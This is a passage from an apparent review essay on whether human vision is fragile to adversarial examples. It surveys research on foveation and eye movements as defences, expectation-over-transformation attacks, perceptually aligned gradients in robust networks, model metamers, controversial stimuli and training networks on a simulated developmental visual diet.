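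Experimenters could use Leonhardt and colleagues' floating ball to measure which way flies turn when shown the altered stripes, random noise of the same size, and changes computed on a convolutional network. For the collision task, they could count escape jumps from objects with the attacked and restored textures. They would also need to record from T4 and T5 cells to tell whether an attack failed because the fly is robust or because the model is inaccurate.

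If the flies turned the wrong way or failed to escape, and the control stimuli had much less effect, an attack computed from a wiring diagram would have worked on a living animal. That would support the hidden-fragility view, but how strongly would depend on the size of the change. A change of 35 grey levels would produce another visible illusion, which is consistent with the robust-brain view. If the change needed fell to a few grey levels as the models improved, the hidden-fragility view's main prediction would have come true in a fly. If textures optimised for g alone worked equally well, the wiring diagram would have added little to what Hassenstein and Reichardt already knew.

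If the flies responded correctly, the recordings would show why. If the T4 and T5 cells didn't respond as predicted, the model was wrong, and the experiment would provide almost no evidence about robustness. If they did respond as predicted and the fly still escaped, some later circuit would be correcting or ignoring the error. That result would better support the view that brains are robust, particularly if the attack kept failing after the researchers refitted the model to the fly's own responses.

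Either result would apply to people only by analogy. The fly circuit detects motion from 721 points of light, while the dispute about human vision mostly concerns recognising objects in photographs. The analogy is closest for motion, because people also see reverse-phi and, as Leonhardt and colleagues point out, the mammalian retina has comparable circuits. Experimenters could show people films optimised to reverse a motion statistic like g, then compare the direction people report with the direction the objects really moved.

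## Eye movements and changes of viewpoint as obstacles to an attack

A picture meant to fool a person has to keep working while her eyes move, much as the textures that fooled the fly model had to keep working while the painted object grew in view. An attacker knows every pixel value in the fixed grid that a network receives. But a person's retina receives a new sample of the picture whenever she moves her eyes, and the attacker doesn't know where she will look next.

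### What a moving eye does to a picture

People see fine detail only near the centre of gaze. Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, put this region at less than 1% of the visual field. Further out, the image blurs and loses colour. A faint pattern of alternating light and dark pixels may be visible at the centre of gaze, but blurring averages it away everywhere else. When the eyes jump, a different part of the pattern becomes sharp.

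The eyes also make tiny involuntary movements called microsaccades. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, say these movements span about 2 to 100 arcminutes (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). People can resolve detail of about 1 arcminute at the centre of gaze, so even the smallest microsaccade shifts the image by more than that. The standard explanation is that microsaccades stop the image from fading. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suggest that they also make vision more robust.

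Most laboratory studies leave out this possible defence. Elsayed and colleagues showed pictures too briefly for most viewers to move their eyes to a second spot, and the monkeys in the recording experiments kept their gaze still. People may therefore be harder to fool in ordinary life than in these experiments. But Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's image changes worked about as well at 800 milliseconds as at 100, even though 800 milliseconds is long enough for several glances. Those changes may, however, have added visible animals to the pictures.

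### A change that works from only one view

A small example shows why movement can defeat an attack. Suppose a network takes a row of 100 pixel values and computes the lead of "cat" over "dog" as a weighted sum, with weights that alternate between +1.2 and −0.8. For a photograph of a cat, the lead is 4. It is still 4 if the gaze shifts by one pixel, because neighbouring pixels in the photograph are alike.

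An attacker who knows the first view lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.05 and raises the others by 0.05. The lead falls by

50 × 1.2 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 5

The lead is now −1, so the network answers "dog". When the gaze shifts by one pixel, every lowered pixel lines up with a negative weight and every raised pixel with a positive one, so the same change raises the lead by 5, to 9. The average lead over the two views is 4, the same as before the attack, so a viewer who combined the views would still see a cat.

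The attacker can average the weights over both views, which gives +0.2 for every pixel. Darkening every pixel by ε then lowers the lead by 20ε in either view, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 0.2, or 51 grey levels. Movement therefore makes the necessary change five times as large, since an attack on one view succeeds once ε exceeds 0.04, or about 10 grey levels.

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, saw a similar effect in three ImageNet networks. They used two gradient-based attacks to find the smallest change that pushed the correct category out of a network's five best guesses. One attack cut top-five accuracy from 78–87% to about 1% or less. When they cropped the attacked pictures to the regions most likely to draw the eye, accuracy recovered to 71–82%. After cropping, the perturbation had to be five to eight times as large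 to fool the network. They think cropping helps because training teaches a network to recognise an object at many positions and sizes, but nothing makes a perturbation work at more than one position and size.

The first attack did not account for cropping. Luo and colleagues also computed changes for a cropped picture, which cut accuracy on that crop to 2% or 3%. Switching to a different crop restored accuracy to between 75% and 84%. In these tests, the defender could always switch crops after the attacker had finished, and the attacker never had to find one change that worked on many crops.

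The tests also used the smallest changes that worked. These only just push a picture over the border between two answers, so almost any disturbance could push it back. When Luo and colleagues instead changed every picture by the same barely visible amount, cropping raised accuracy by only 30 to 40 percentage points.

### Attacking many views at once

An attacker can do for a real network what averaging the weights did in the example. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the method, which they named expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of possible views and looks for the altered picture x′ that maximises

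average over views t of [ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture, t(x′) is the altered picture as seen from view t, and P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's target category y′. The second term penalises visible changes. The distance d compares the two pictures as they appear from view t, on a colour scale designed to match human judgments of difference, and λ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the attacker draws some random views, computes the gradient for each and adjusts the altered picture in the average direction.

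The same formula works for solid objects if x is the pattern of colours on the surface and t produces an image of the object from a given angle and distance, in a given light. Each pixel in that image is a weighted sum of points on the surface, so the attacker can compute the gradient with respect to the surface colours.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues used this method to design the surface of a toy turtle, with "rifle" as a randomly chosen target, and had it 3D-printed in colour. Their simulated views included camera noise and errors in the printer's colours. They then photographed the turtle 100 times while moving around it. A standard ImageNet network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and correctly in 2. The same network classified a turtle with ordinary colouring correctly every time. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less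 successful, and 59 photographs of it were classified as espresso and 10 as a baseball.

So a network can misclassify an object from nearly all of a hundred viewpoints. A vote over all its views of the turtle would give "rifle". People still see a turtle, so the paint has not changed what the object is or what it appears to be to them.

An attack that has to work across more views requires a larger change. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues report that an attack can alter a picture less if it only has to survive rotation than if it also has to survive shifts and changes of size. By their measure of visible difference per pixel, the average change was about a hundred times as large for simulated solid objects as for flat pictures, though neither figure is the smallest change that would have worked.

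The method can also fail if the views vary too much. If each view replaced every pixel with a random value, no change to the picture could survive, but the cat would also be unrecognisable. A useful range of views has to leave objects recognisable. Even within that limit, the smallest change that works from every view could be large enough to alter what the picture shows. This was not so for the turtle, which was tested on one standard network over one range of views, but a person's eyes and brain might be different.

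### Networks with a simulated retina

Foveation, the loss of detail away from the centre of gaze, could also help even if the attacker can predict the gaze, because a network that learns from partly blurred pictures may rely less on fine patterns. Two studies tested this by letting the attacker know exactly where the network would look.

In *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) resampled each picture as the retina does, densely near a fixation point and sparsely further away. They ran their network at five fixed fixation points, the centre and one towards each corner, and averaged the scores. They attacked the network with projected gradient descent, and adapted the attack to the defence by computing gradients through the resampling and all five fixations. In one further experiment, they chose the fixations at random and averaged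 the gradient over five draws.

On ten ImageNet categories, the resampling and a related method that combined crops of several sizes improved accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points against attacks with budgets of up to 5 grey levels. The protection shrank quickly as the budget grew. Even when the retinal network counted as fooled only if the correct category dropped out of its top three, it withstood the attack on 60% of pictures at 2.5 grey levels, 24% at 5 and 1% at 13.

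Reddy and colleagues also measured how much an attack's success depended on access to the target network. When each pixel could change by about one grey level, changes computed on a standard network left the retinal network with 93% accuracy, while changes computed on the retinal network itself reduced it to 56%. Attacks on people can only use changes computed on other systems.

Shah and Raj's method, R-Blur, blurs the picture instead of resampling it. It adds noise, then increases the blur and reduces the colour with distance from the fixation point. The network processed each picture with five fixation points chosen by DeepGaze-III, a model that predicts where people look. Shah and Raj attacked it with 25 steps of an improved form of projected gradient descent, and computed gradients through the blur. They kept the noise and the fixation points fixed, so again the attacker faced no unpredictable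 changes.

They also tested Reddy and colleagues' resampling and an adversarially trained network. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet.

| Network | Clean pictures | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.3% | 0.1% |
| Reddy and colleagues' resampling | 67.7% | 2.2% |
| R-Blur | 60.5% | 17.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 61.3% | 43.5% |

R-Blur clearly helped, but it lowered clean accuracy about as much as adversarial training did and gave much less protection. On ImageNet and a similar large dataset, its accuracy fell to between 18% and 22% when the attacker could change each pixel value by one grey level, a quarter of the usual limit.

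The gains are probably real, because Shah and Raj checked them with a method that can guarantee, with high statistical confidence, that no change up to a given ℓ2 size will alter the model's answer. For ℓ2 sizes of 0.5 and 1, the guaranteed accuracy was close to the accuracy they had measured under attack. But most of the gain came from parts of the method other than eye movements. When they removed parts one at a time, the noise added in training mattered most, then the graded blur, then the use of five fixations instead of one.

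Luo and colleagues tested what happens when a viewer looks somewhere the attacker did not expect. Reddy and colleagues, and Shah and Raj, mostly tested the features that a network learns from foveated pictures. People have both advantages, so an attack on a model of human vision should average over the places a person is likely to look and compute gradients through the blur in peripheral vision. The attacker could estimate those places with a model like DeepGaze-III.

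### A dispute over a defence inspired by eye movements

Fort and Lakshminarayanan made the strongest claim for this kind of defence. They gave a network four copies of each picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. Each copy had its own random noise, shift of up to three pixels, and small changes in contrast and colour. They meant this to imitate the stream of different images that moving eyes send to the brain.

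The second part of the defence was unrelated to the eyes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that an attack on a network's final answer barely affects the answers they could read out from its earlier layers, so they combined the answers from many layers. Their method, CrossMax, first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, which prevents one layer with very large scores from dominating. It then shifts each category's scores so that the highest across layers is 0, and uses only the third-highest score for each category.

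Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, without adversarial training. The best adversarially trained networks at the time reached 74% and 43%. The copies at several resolutions gave 41% and 25% by themselves, and combining layers and networks added the rest. The researchers used the version of AutoAttack intended for networks with random parts, but measured the CIFAR-10 figure on only 128 pictures, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

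Zhang, Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr then attacked the defence with methods adapted to it, but their first results were wrong. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code had let changes grow to as much as 160 grey levels instead of 8. The attack ran in stages, and the code measured each stage's change from the end of the previous stage instead of from the original picture.

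The corrected report, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues' *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), also includes a second team's attack. The table shows robust accuracy on 100 pictures from each collection. From the fourth row on, each attack extends the one above it.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
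| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Changes computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random alterations | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging, and changes to the steps and the loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack, which suggests that this voting rule had been hiding useful gradients. At first, averaging over the random shifts and noise took off only another 5 points. More averaging contributed to the last drop, but the table doesn't separate its effect from those of the other adjustments.

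A separate test could have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack, which found one for only 60% of the pictures. Because the attack misses so many adversarial examples that are known to exist, its failures cannot show that a network has few of them.

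Fort replied that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" when attacks respect the limit. The corrected figures are compatible with this, since a standard network would keep less than 11%. Zhang and colleagues attacked networks trained with the released code, not the larger combination behind the 72% figure, which was not public. The larger combination might do better, but its reported accuracy was measured with the same kind of attack that had overestimated the smaller one's accuracy.

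Fort also says that properly limited attacks on this defence often produce changes that make sense to people. If so, some of the network's apparent errors may be due to real changes to what the images show. Zhang and colleagues agree that some of their changes, including one from cat to dog, look like the new category, but say that others do not. Such content changes could explain a fall from 89% to 11% only if they were far more common here than the roughly 10% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimated for a different attack and network.

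### Larger changes or more work

None of these defences removed adversarial examples once the attack took account of them. They did make attacks harder, in two ways that have different implications for people. In the two-view example, the attacker needed a change five times as large. That is real robustness, because no amount of computing would make a smaller change work. In the dispute over Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence, much of the added difficulty was extra computation, and the attack still succeeded within the original limit of 8 grey levels.

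If eye movements greatly increase the size of the change needed to fool a person, the robust-brain view could be correct partly for that reason. The view is about vision with moving eyes, so fragility during a single fixed glance would not count against it. If eye movements only make a suitable change harder to find, people could still be fragile, and the movements would be one more reason why nobody has noticed.

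The effect also depends on whether the attacker can change the picture while someone looks at it. A printed picture has to work for every glance. A screen connected to an eye tracker could show a new perturbation each time the eyes moved, much as Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues did when they simulated glances for monkeys. Reddy and colleagues raise the possibility that such attacks could fool people.

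To compare these cases, researchers could fit a foveated network to people's answers and use it to compute three changes to a picture: one for a single fixation, one averaged over many likely fixations, and one that the screen updated as the eyes moved. All three would have the same limit on how much they could alter the picture, and viewers would look freely for as long as they liked. If only the updated change caused errors, eye movements would be protecting people from fixed pictures. If the averaged change also worked, researchers would have to check that it had not simply drawn a new object, since a drawn object also keeps its effect when the eyes move. The same people could judge the altered pictures with their gaze held still, which would show how much of any resistance came from eye movements and how much from the rest of the visual system.

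## What robust networks share with human vision, and where they part from it

Anyone who uses a model to design an attack on a person has to assume that the model and the person respond to the same features of a picture. Adversarially trained networks fit this assumption better than standard ones. If someone repeatedly changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat to raise a standard network's score for "dog", the result looks like a grainy copy of the cat, whereas the same procedure with an adversarially trained network makes parts of a dog appear.

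Researchers call this property "perceptually aligned gradients". Tsipras and colleagues first described it, and Santurkar and colleagues (2019) then produced recognisable pictures with a robust classifier trained only to sort them. The property doesn't depend on training with attacked images. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, also found it in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which averages a network's answers over many noisy copies of a picture. Perceptually aligned gradients probably explain why, in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, image changes computed on robust networks altered people's answers while those computed on a standard network hardly did.

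### Why robust training has this effect

One explanation is that robust networks learn features more like those people use. In a task that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, for example, an attacker can raise a standard classifier's score most efficiently by slightly changing thousands of weak features, which in a picture would look like noise. To raise a robust classifier's score, the attacker has to change the one strong feature.

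Robust training discourages sensitivity to changes in every direction, so it is not obvious why networks stay sensitive to visible features. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose that robust training mostly removes sensitivity to changes that lead away from natural pictures, because removing it does not reduce accuracy.

A small example shows why. Suppose a picture has only two pixel values, a and b, which are always equal in natural pictures. Two classifiers compute the scores

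a + b  and  101a − 99b

The two scores are identical on natural pictures, so ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either classifier. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b by 0.01 makes the picture unnatural. This change leaves the first score the same but raises the second by 2, as much as turning a natural picture from black to white would.

The first classifier's gradient is (1, 1), which points towards a brighter natural picture, while the second's is (101, −99), which points almost directly away from natural pictures. If training penalised the squared length of the gradient, the penalty would be 2 for the first classifier and 20,002 for the second. Training would therefore favour the first, with no loss of accuracy. Shrinking that gradient further would weaken the response to real differences in brightness, so the accuracy term in the training objective counteracts it.

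Srinivas and colleagues proved a general result: for very small random changes, the share of a network's sensitivity that comes from unnatural directions equals the share of the gradient's squared length in those directions. In the example, that share is zero for the first classifier and 99.99% for the second. They also proved that an ideal classifier, which uses the exact probability of every picture in every category, has gradients only in the parts of a picture that distinguish the categories. For cats and dogs photographed against the same range of backgrounds, those parts are the animals.

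The experiments mostly fit this account. As the robust training of CIFAR-10 networks was strengthened, the networks first became less sensitive to unnatural changes, while their sensitivity to natural changes stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, they also became less sensitive to natural changes, and their accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most natural at intermediate strengths. A system can therefore be so robust that it misses changes that matter.

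They did not prove that robust training must work this way. They also scored how natural a gradient looked by using another network to measure its similarity to the gradients of an image generator. That network's scores tend to match human judgments, but no people judged these gradients.

### Training for meaningful gradients

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested the converse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks to have meaningful gradients without showing them any attacked pictures, then measured the networks' robustness. For each training picture and category, they supplied a target direction and penalised the network if its gradient pointed elsewhere.

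The simplest target pointed from the picture towards one arbitrary photograph of the category. The best came from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that can estimate how to change a noisy picture to make it more probable. By Bayes' rule,

∇ log P(dog | x) = ∇ log P(x | dog) − ∇ log P(x)

The first term on the right points towards more probable pictures of dogs, and the second towards more probable pictures in general. Their difference should contain only what makes a picture more dog-like. The table gives the accuracy of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack used for the attacked pictures.

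| Training | Clean pictures | ℓ2 budget of 0.5 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one photograph | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

So training for meaningful gradients produces robustness. Increasing the weight of the gradient penalty also made the gradients look more meaningful and the networks more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training photographs, the diffusion method reached 66.0% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with about 46% for adversarial training.

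But resemblance to human perception may not fully explain the gain in robustness. The direction towards one arbitrary photograph of a dog includes that photograph's background and lighting, so it is a crude guide to what makes a picture look like a dog. Yet it produced most of the gain at the ℓ2 budget. Perhaps any gradient that points towards real pictures, instead of fine noise, makes a network harder to fool. The protection was also limited, since even the diffusion method left the network wrong on three-quarters of pictures at 8/255.

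### From meaningful gradients to brains

Ganz and colleagues explain their hypothesis by analogy with people, who can describe how a picture would have to change for them to change their answer. The analogy suggests that if only meaningful changes can change a robust system's answer, a sufficiently robust brain would have no adversarial examples, because giving a different answer when the content changes is not an error.

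The argument has a gap, because a change can consist entirely of dog features and still be too faint to turn a cat into a dog. A network that switches to "dog" at a fainter muzzle than people do makes an error, even though only dog features caused the switch. Robust networks do misclassify pictures that people can still recognise. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, the attack fooled their best network on more than 1,200 pictures for which the raters' answers still supported the original label.

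Even if the network failed because it was not robust enough, as a defender can reply, a person could have the same flaw. A faint muzzle could make her report a dog while the cat was still plain to see. Meaningful gradients don't rule this out, because they don't guarantee that her boundary between "cat" and "dog" is in the right place.

The word "meaningful" is also a problem, because here it means meaningful to people, which is an independent standard for a network but not for a person. The change that most strongly makes a person say "dog" will probably look dog-like to her, whether it exploits a flaw in her vision or adds a real feature.

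### Images that a network cannot tell from a photograph

Gradients at photographs also reveal little about how a network responds to images that are unlike photographs. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) studied such images in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph at some stage of a network, however different the two look.

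To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activity at one stage for a photograph, then adjusted the pixels of an image of random static until its activity matched. Each stage in these networks receives input only from earlier ones, so all later stages matched too, and the network gave the same answer for both images. People then saw the adjusted image and chose which of 16 categories it belonged to. If the network had discarded only information that people don't need for recognition, people should have recognised the object.

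When metamers were matched at the last stages of ten standard networks, people's recognition of them fell almost to chance, and many looked like static. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results. Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise in every version that Feather and colleagues tried, while training on random noise of the same size did not. But metamers from the late stages were still harder to recognise than photographs.

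More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, that were about equally robust. One had blurring added before the steps that discard pixels, and the other had a first stage modelled on the primary visual cortex. The version with blurring had much more recognisable metamers, so copying a feature of the brain did not bring a network closer to human vision on this test.

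These failures are the reverse of adversarial examples, which change a network's answer while the content stays the same. An unrecognisable metamer keeps the answer after the visible content has gone. A network can resist adversarial examples and still make this error. Feather and colleagues' results count against the idea that robust networks see as people do. They don't show that small changes could fool a robust brain, because the metamers could be any distance from the photograph.

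Other networks also mostly failed to recognise metamers made from standard networks, and the ones they did recognise tended to be those that people recognised. Much of what a standard network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. People might have such peculiarities too, but making metamers for a person would require access to that person's brain. Feather and colleagues think people are less likely to have them, because adversarial training and design changes reduced them in networks. This result shows that a recognition system can have fewer peculiarities, but it does not establish that human vision does.

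### Images that divide robust networks

Reznik and colleagues looked for controversial stimuli, which are images that robust networks classify differently. They report that an earlier experiment by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this with small pictures by adjusting the pixels directly. When a robust network and a standard one classified an image differently, people's answers tended to match the robust network's. But the images that two robust networks classified differently were often unrecognisable, so people's answers to them revealed little about where people draw the border between categories.

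To get images with recognisable forms, Reznik and colleagues searched the inputs of an image generator instead. They used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, which use self-attention. For each search they chose two of the networks and gave each a different target, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. The search then minimised

−log P₁(lion | x) − log P₂(race car | x)

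This sum is close to zero only if the first network is nearly certain that image x shows a lion and the second is nearly certain that it shows a race car. The four networks form six pairs, and the eight categories form 56 ordered pairs of targets. With three images for each combination, there were 1,008 images in total.

Sixty people each judged 168 of the images, so every image received ten judgments. They had no time limit and chose between the two target categories without knowing that the labels came from rival networks.

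| Source of the prediction | How often it matched one person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images that targeted it | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| The same four, on images that targeted two of the others | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust networks, on all images | 60.7% to 73.2% (average 67.3%) |
| One other participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | about 85% to 87% |

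Ambiguous pictures do not explain why the networks did poorly on the images that targeted them. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the targeted networks matched it only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the networks matched their answers 48.0% to 52.6% of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched about 93% of the time. A measure that also took confidence into account found a match only for the two convolutional networks, and it was weak.

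The design partly determined this result, however. The two targeted networks always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them, and the average for the four networks had to be 50% however well they modelled human vision. But any single network could have scored well above the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network that matched the average viewer's preferences scored 85.5% to 87.9%, and no real network came near this. If all four were equally close to human vision, each would score about 50%, no matter how close that was.

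On about half the images that targeted a network, people chose the category that the network had rejected. This score of 50% shows that a search can find images on which each of these networks disagrees with people, but it doesn't measure how often they disagree in general.

### Why targeting matters

Networks that the search did not target did better; the 17 additional ones scored 60.7% to 73.2%. Much of each targeted network's failure was therefore specific to that network, as with metamers. Testing a network only on images designed to fool other networks would overestimate how closely it matches people.

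The same caution applies to the people in this experiment, because nobody searched for images on which they would disagree with each other. If an experimenter could query two people as freely as two networks, the search would probably find images on which they confidently disagreed, even if they agreed on nearly every ordinary photograph.

Nobody can run that search on people, because at the participants' pace a search of the maximum length would take more than 18 hours, and each answer would be much less informative than a network's probabilities. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether individual people have similar peculiarities.

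The comparison with the 17 additional networks is fairer but still not equal. These networks agreed with individual people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. But the search selected images to make robust networks disagree, and several of the 17 have designs similar to those of the targeted networks, so these images may be unusually hard for networks of this type. The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. The gap between networks and people might be smaller on randomly chosen pictures.

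Among the 17 networks, those that were more robust or more accurate on clean images did not agree more closely with people. With so few networks, only a strong relationship would have been detectable, but Reznik and colleagues' explanation is plausible. Adversarial training keeps a network's answers steady within 4 grey levels of photographs, but it does not directly constrain the answers for images further away, which the search could also reach.

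Their experiment therefore shows that two systems can both withstand small changes to photographs and still place the borders between categories differently, but it doesn't show that small changes could fool a robust brain. An attacker who uses a robust network to make a cat look more like a dog may change the picture in a way that matters to people but misjudge how large the change needs to be.

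Reznik and colleagues suggest training networks not only to tell categories apart but also to model what the members of each category look like. In Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte's experiment with small images, classifiers of this kind predicted people's choices better. Nobody has yet tested whether they do the same for controversial images at the scale of ImageNet.

### The same comparison in hearing

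Controversial stimuli can also show which network better predicts brain activity. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared a standard and an adversarially trained network for recognising spoken words. The researchers fitted both to fMRI scans of people listening to natural sounds. The two networks predicted activity in auditory cortex about equally well, but their predictions were too similar for the scans to show which network was better.

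They therefore synthesised sounds for which the two networks' predictions were nearly uncorrelated throughout auditory cortex. Some resembled speech, and others were clouds of tones or pulsing noise. When six new people heard them in the scanner, the standard network's predictions were almost useless, while the robust network's were slightly more accurate than they had been for natural sounds. A later version of the work, *Neural prediction decorrelation reveals that adversarial robustness substantially improves DNN prediction accuracy* (2026), reports that the robust network did substantially better in every region tested.

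Robust training does not always improve predictions of brain activity. *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose differences between predictive encoding models* (2024) reports that adversarial training made models of human fMRI responses more robust but less accurate. This may be compatible with Skrill and colleagues' result, because they fitted their models to a network that had already been adversarially trained for word recognition, whereas the 2024 work adversarially trained the models of brain responses themselves.

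The results in hearing don't show that auditory cortex is robust, because the synthesised sounds were not slightly altered copies of natural ones. They also come only from comparing a robust network with a standard one, and in similar comparisons in vision, people had already tended to agree with the robust network. A closer counterpart to Reznik and colleagues' experiment would use sounds for which several robust networks made conflicting predictions. If none of those networks predicted a listener's scans nearly as well as other listeners' scans did, robust networks would have the same shortcoming in hearing as in vision.

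## Training networks on what a growing child sees

Most robust networks become robust by training on pictures altered to fool them, which children don't see. If human vision is robust, its robustness must have another source. One hypothesis is that it comes from what the visual system sees, and in what order, without any special wiring. A baby's vision is blurred, low in contrast and weakly coloured at first, and sharpens over years. Babies have to learn from coarse outlines because they can't see fine detail, and on this hypothesis they keep relying on outlines after they can see it. Networks usually train on sharp colour photographs from the start.

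Some of the support comes from children born with cataracts. Lu, Thorat and colleagues note in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) that these children can have lasting trouble recognising how features are arranged, even after surgery, and suggest this is because they missed part of the gradual early development of vision. But the cataracts also deprived them of most patterned vision for a time, which could have caused the trouble by itself.

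In 2018, Lukas Vogelsang and colleagues tested the idea on a network that recognised faces. According to *Potential role of developmental experience in the emergence of the parvo-magno distinction* (2025), training the network on blurred pictures and then sharp ones produced first-layer filters that combined information over larger areas, and led to the best recognition across different levels of blur. The experiment didn't involve adversarial attacks.

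### A schedule from birth to age 25

Lu and colleagues went further by changing three aspects of vision together over the course of training. They collected measurements of people from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to the data, and filtered each training picture to match the network's simulated age.

The first filter is a blur whose width in pixels is

σ = 4 · (20/600) · w / (100 · x)

Here w is the width of the picture and x is visual acuity as a fraction. A newborn's acuity is about 20/600, meaning she has to be 20 feet away to see what an adult with normal sight sees from 600 feet. For a picture 224 pixels wide, σ is about 9 pixels for a newborn and 0.3 pixels for an adult.

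The second filter imitates contrast sensitivity, the ability to see faint patterns. It splits the picture into waves of different widths and deletes every wave whose power is below

T = P · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest wave, C is contrast sensitivity as a share of its adult level, t is age in months, and β and λ are settings. In the main version β is 0.0001, so the filter removes every wave with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power for a newborn, whose C is near zero, and removes none for an adult, whose C is 1. The third filter mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, and the share of colour rises with age.

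Lu and colleagues trained three versions of a ResNet-50 for 300 passes through the images. In the slowest version, the simulated age rose by one month per pass and reached 25 years only at the end. It rose by two months per pass in the balanced version and by four in the fastest, so fewer of their passes simulated immature vision.

The clearest effect was on the choice between shape and texture. When the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, adults go by the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on 1.5 million photographs went by the shape 34% of the time, while the fast, balanced and slow versions did so 70%, 83% and 90% of the time. On ordinary photographs, the fast version was slightly more accurate than the standard network (65.0% against 63.0%), but the balanced version was 4.3 points less accurate.

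Contrast mattered more than blur here, though most earlier work had focused on blur. The contrast filter alone raised the preference for shape to 73%, compared with 41% for the blur filter alone.

The balanced network was also more robust to 16 kinds of ordinary image corruption, such as noise, rain and pixelation. When the corruption was severe, it was about twice as accurate as the standard network on pictures with noise, blur or bad weather, and three to four times as accurate on pictures with defects such as heavy compression.

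### Attacks smaller than one grey level

Lu and colleagues used three white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent and the fast gradient method. The last takes one step along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so its budget is presumably an ℓ2 distance. The table gives accuracy at the largest budget for each attack. The grey levels assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and, for the ℓ2 attack, that the change is spread evenly over a 224 by 224 picture.

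| Attack | Budgets tested | Largest budget in grey levels | Standard network | Balanced diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 0.26 | 17% | 40% |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.0001 to 0.001 | about 0.26 | 11% | 39% |
| Fast gradient | 0.001 to 0.3 | about 0.2 | 13% | 32% |

The gains are large, but the ℓ∞ budgets are tiny. Lu and colleagues didn't test their networks at the usual ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels, which is about 16 times their largest. So their results can't show whether the diet protects a network against the attacks that adversarially trained networks are built to resist.

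They also report success against "black-box attacks", which in their tests meant adding random noise. The noise was large, with nominal sizes from 10 to 100, and the balanced network was about three times as accurate as the standard one under the strongest black-and-white speckles. But these are corruption tests, because the noise is not computed to mislead a network, as it would be in a query or transfer attack.

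Lu and colleagues also compared the diet with adversarial training, using control networks trained on attacks with budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. As expected, these networks did well against the gradient attacks. The diet's advantages were in the other tests. It gave about twice the accuracy under the strongest speckle noise, did as well or better on most ordinary corruptions, though not compression, and produced a stronger bias towards shape. It also took less than a quarter of the computing time. Lu and colleagues call the diet a "competitive alternative" to adversarial training, which is fair for corruption but not established for optimised attacks.

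### Why resisting corruption is not enough

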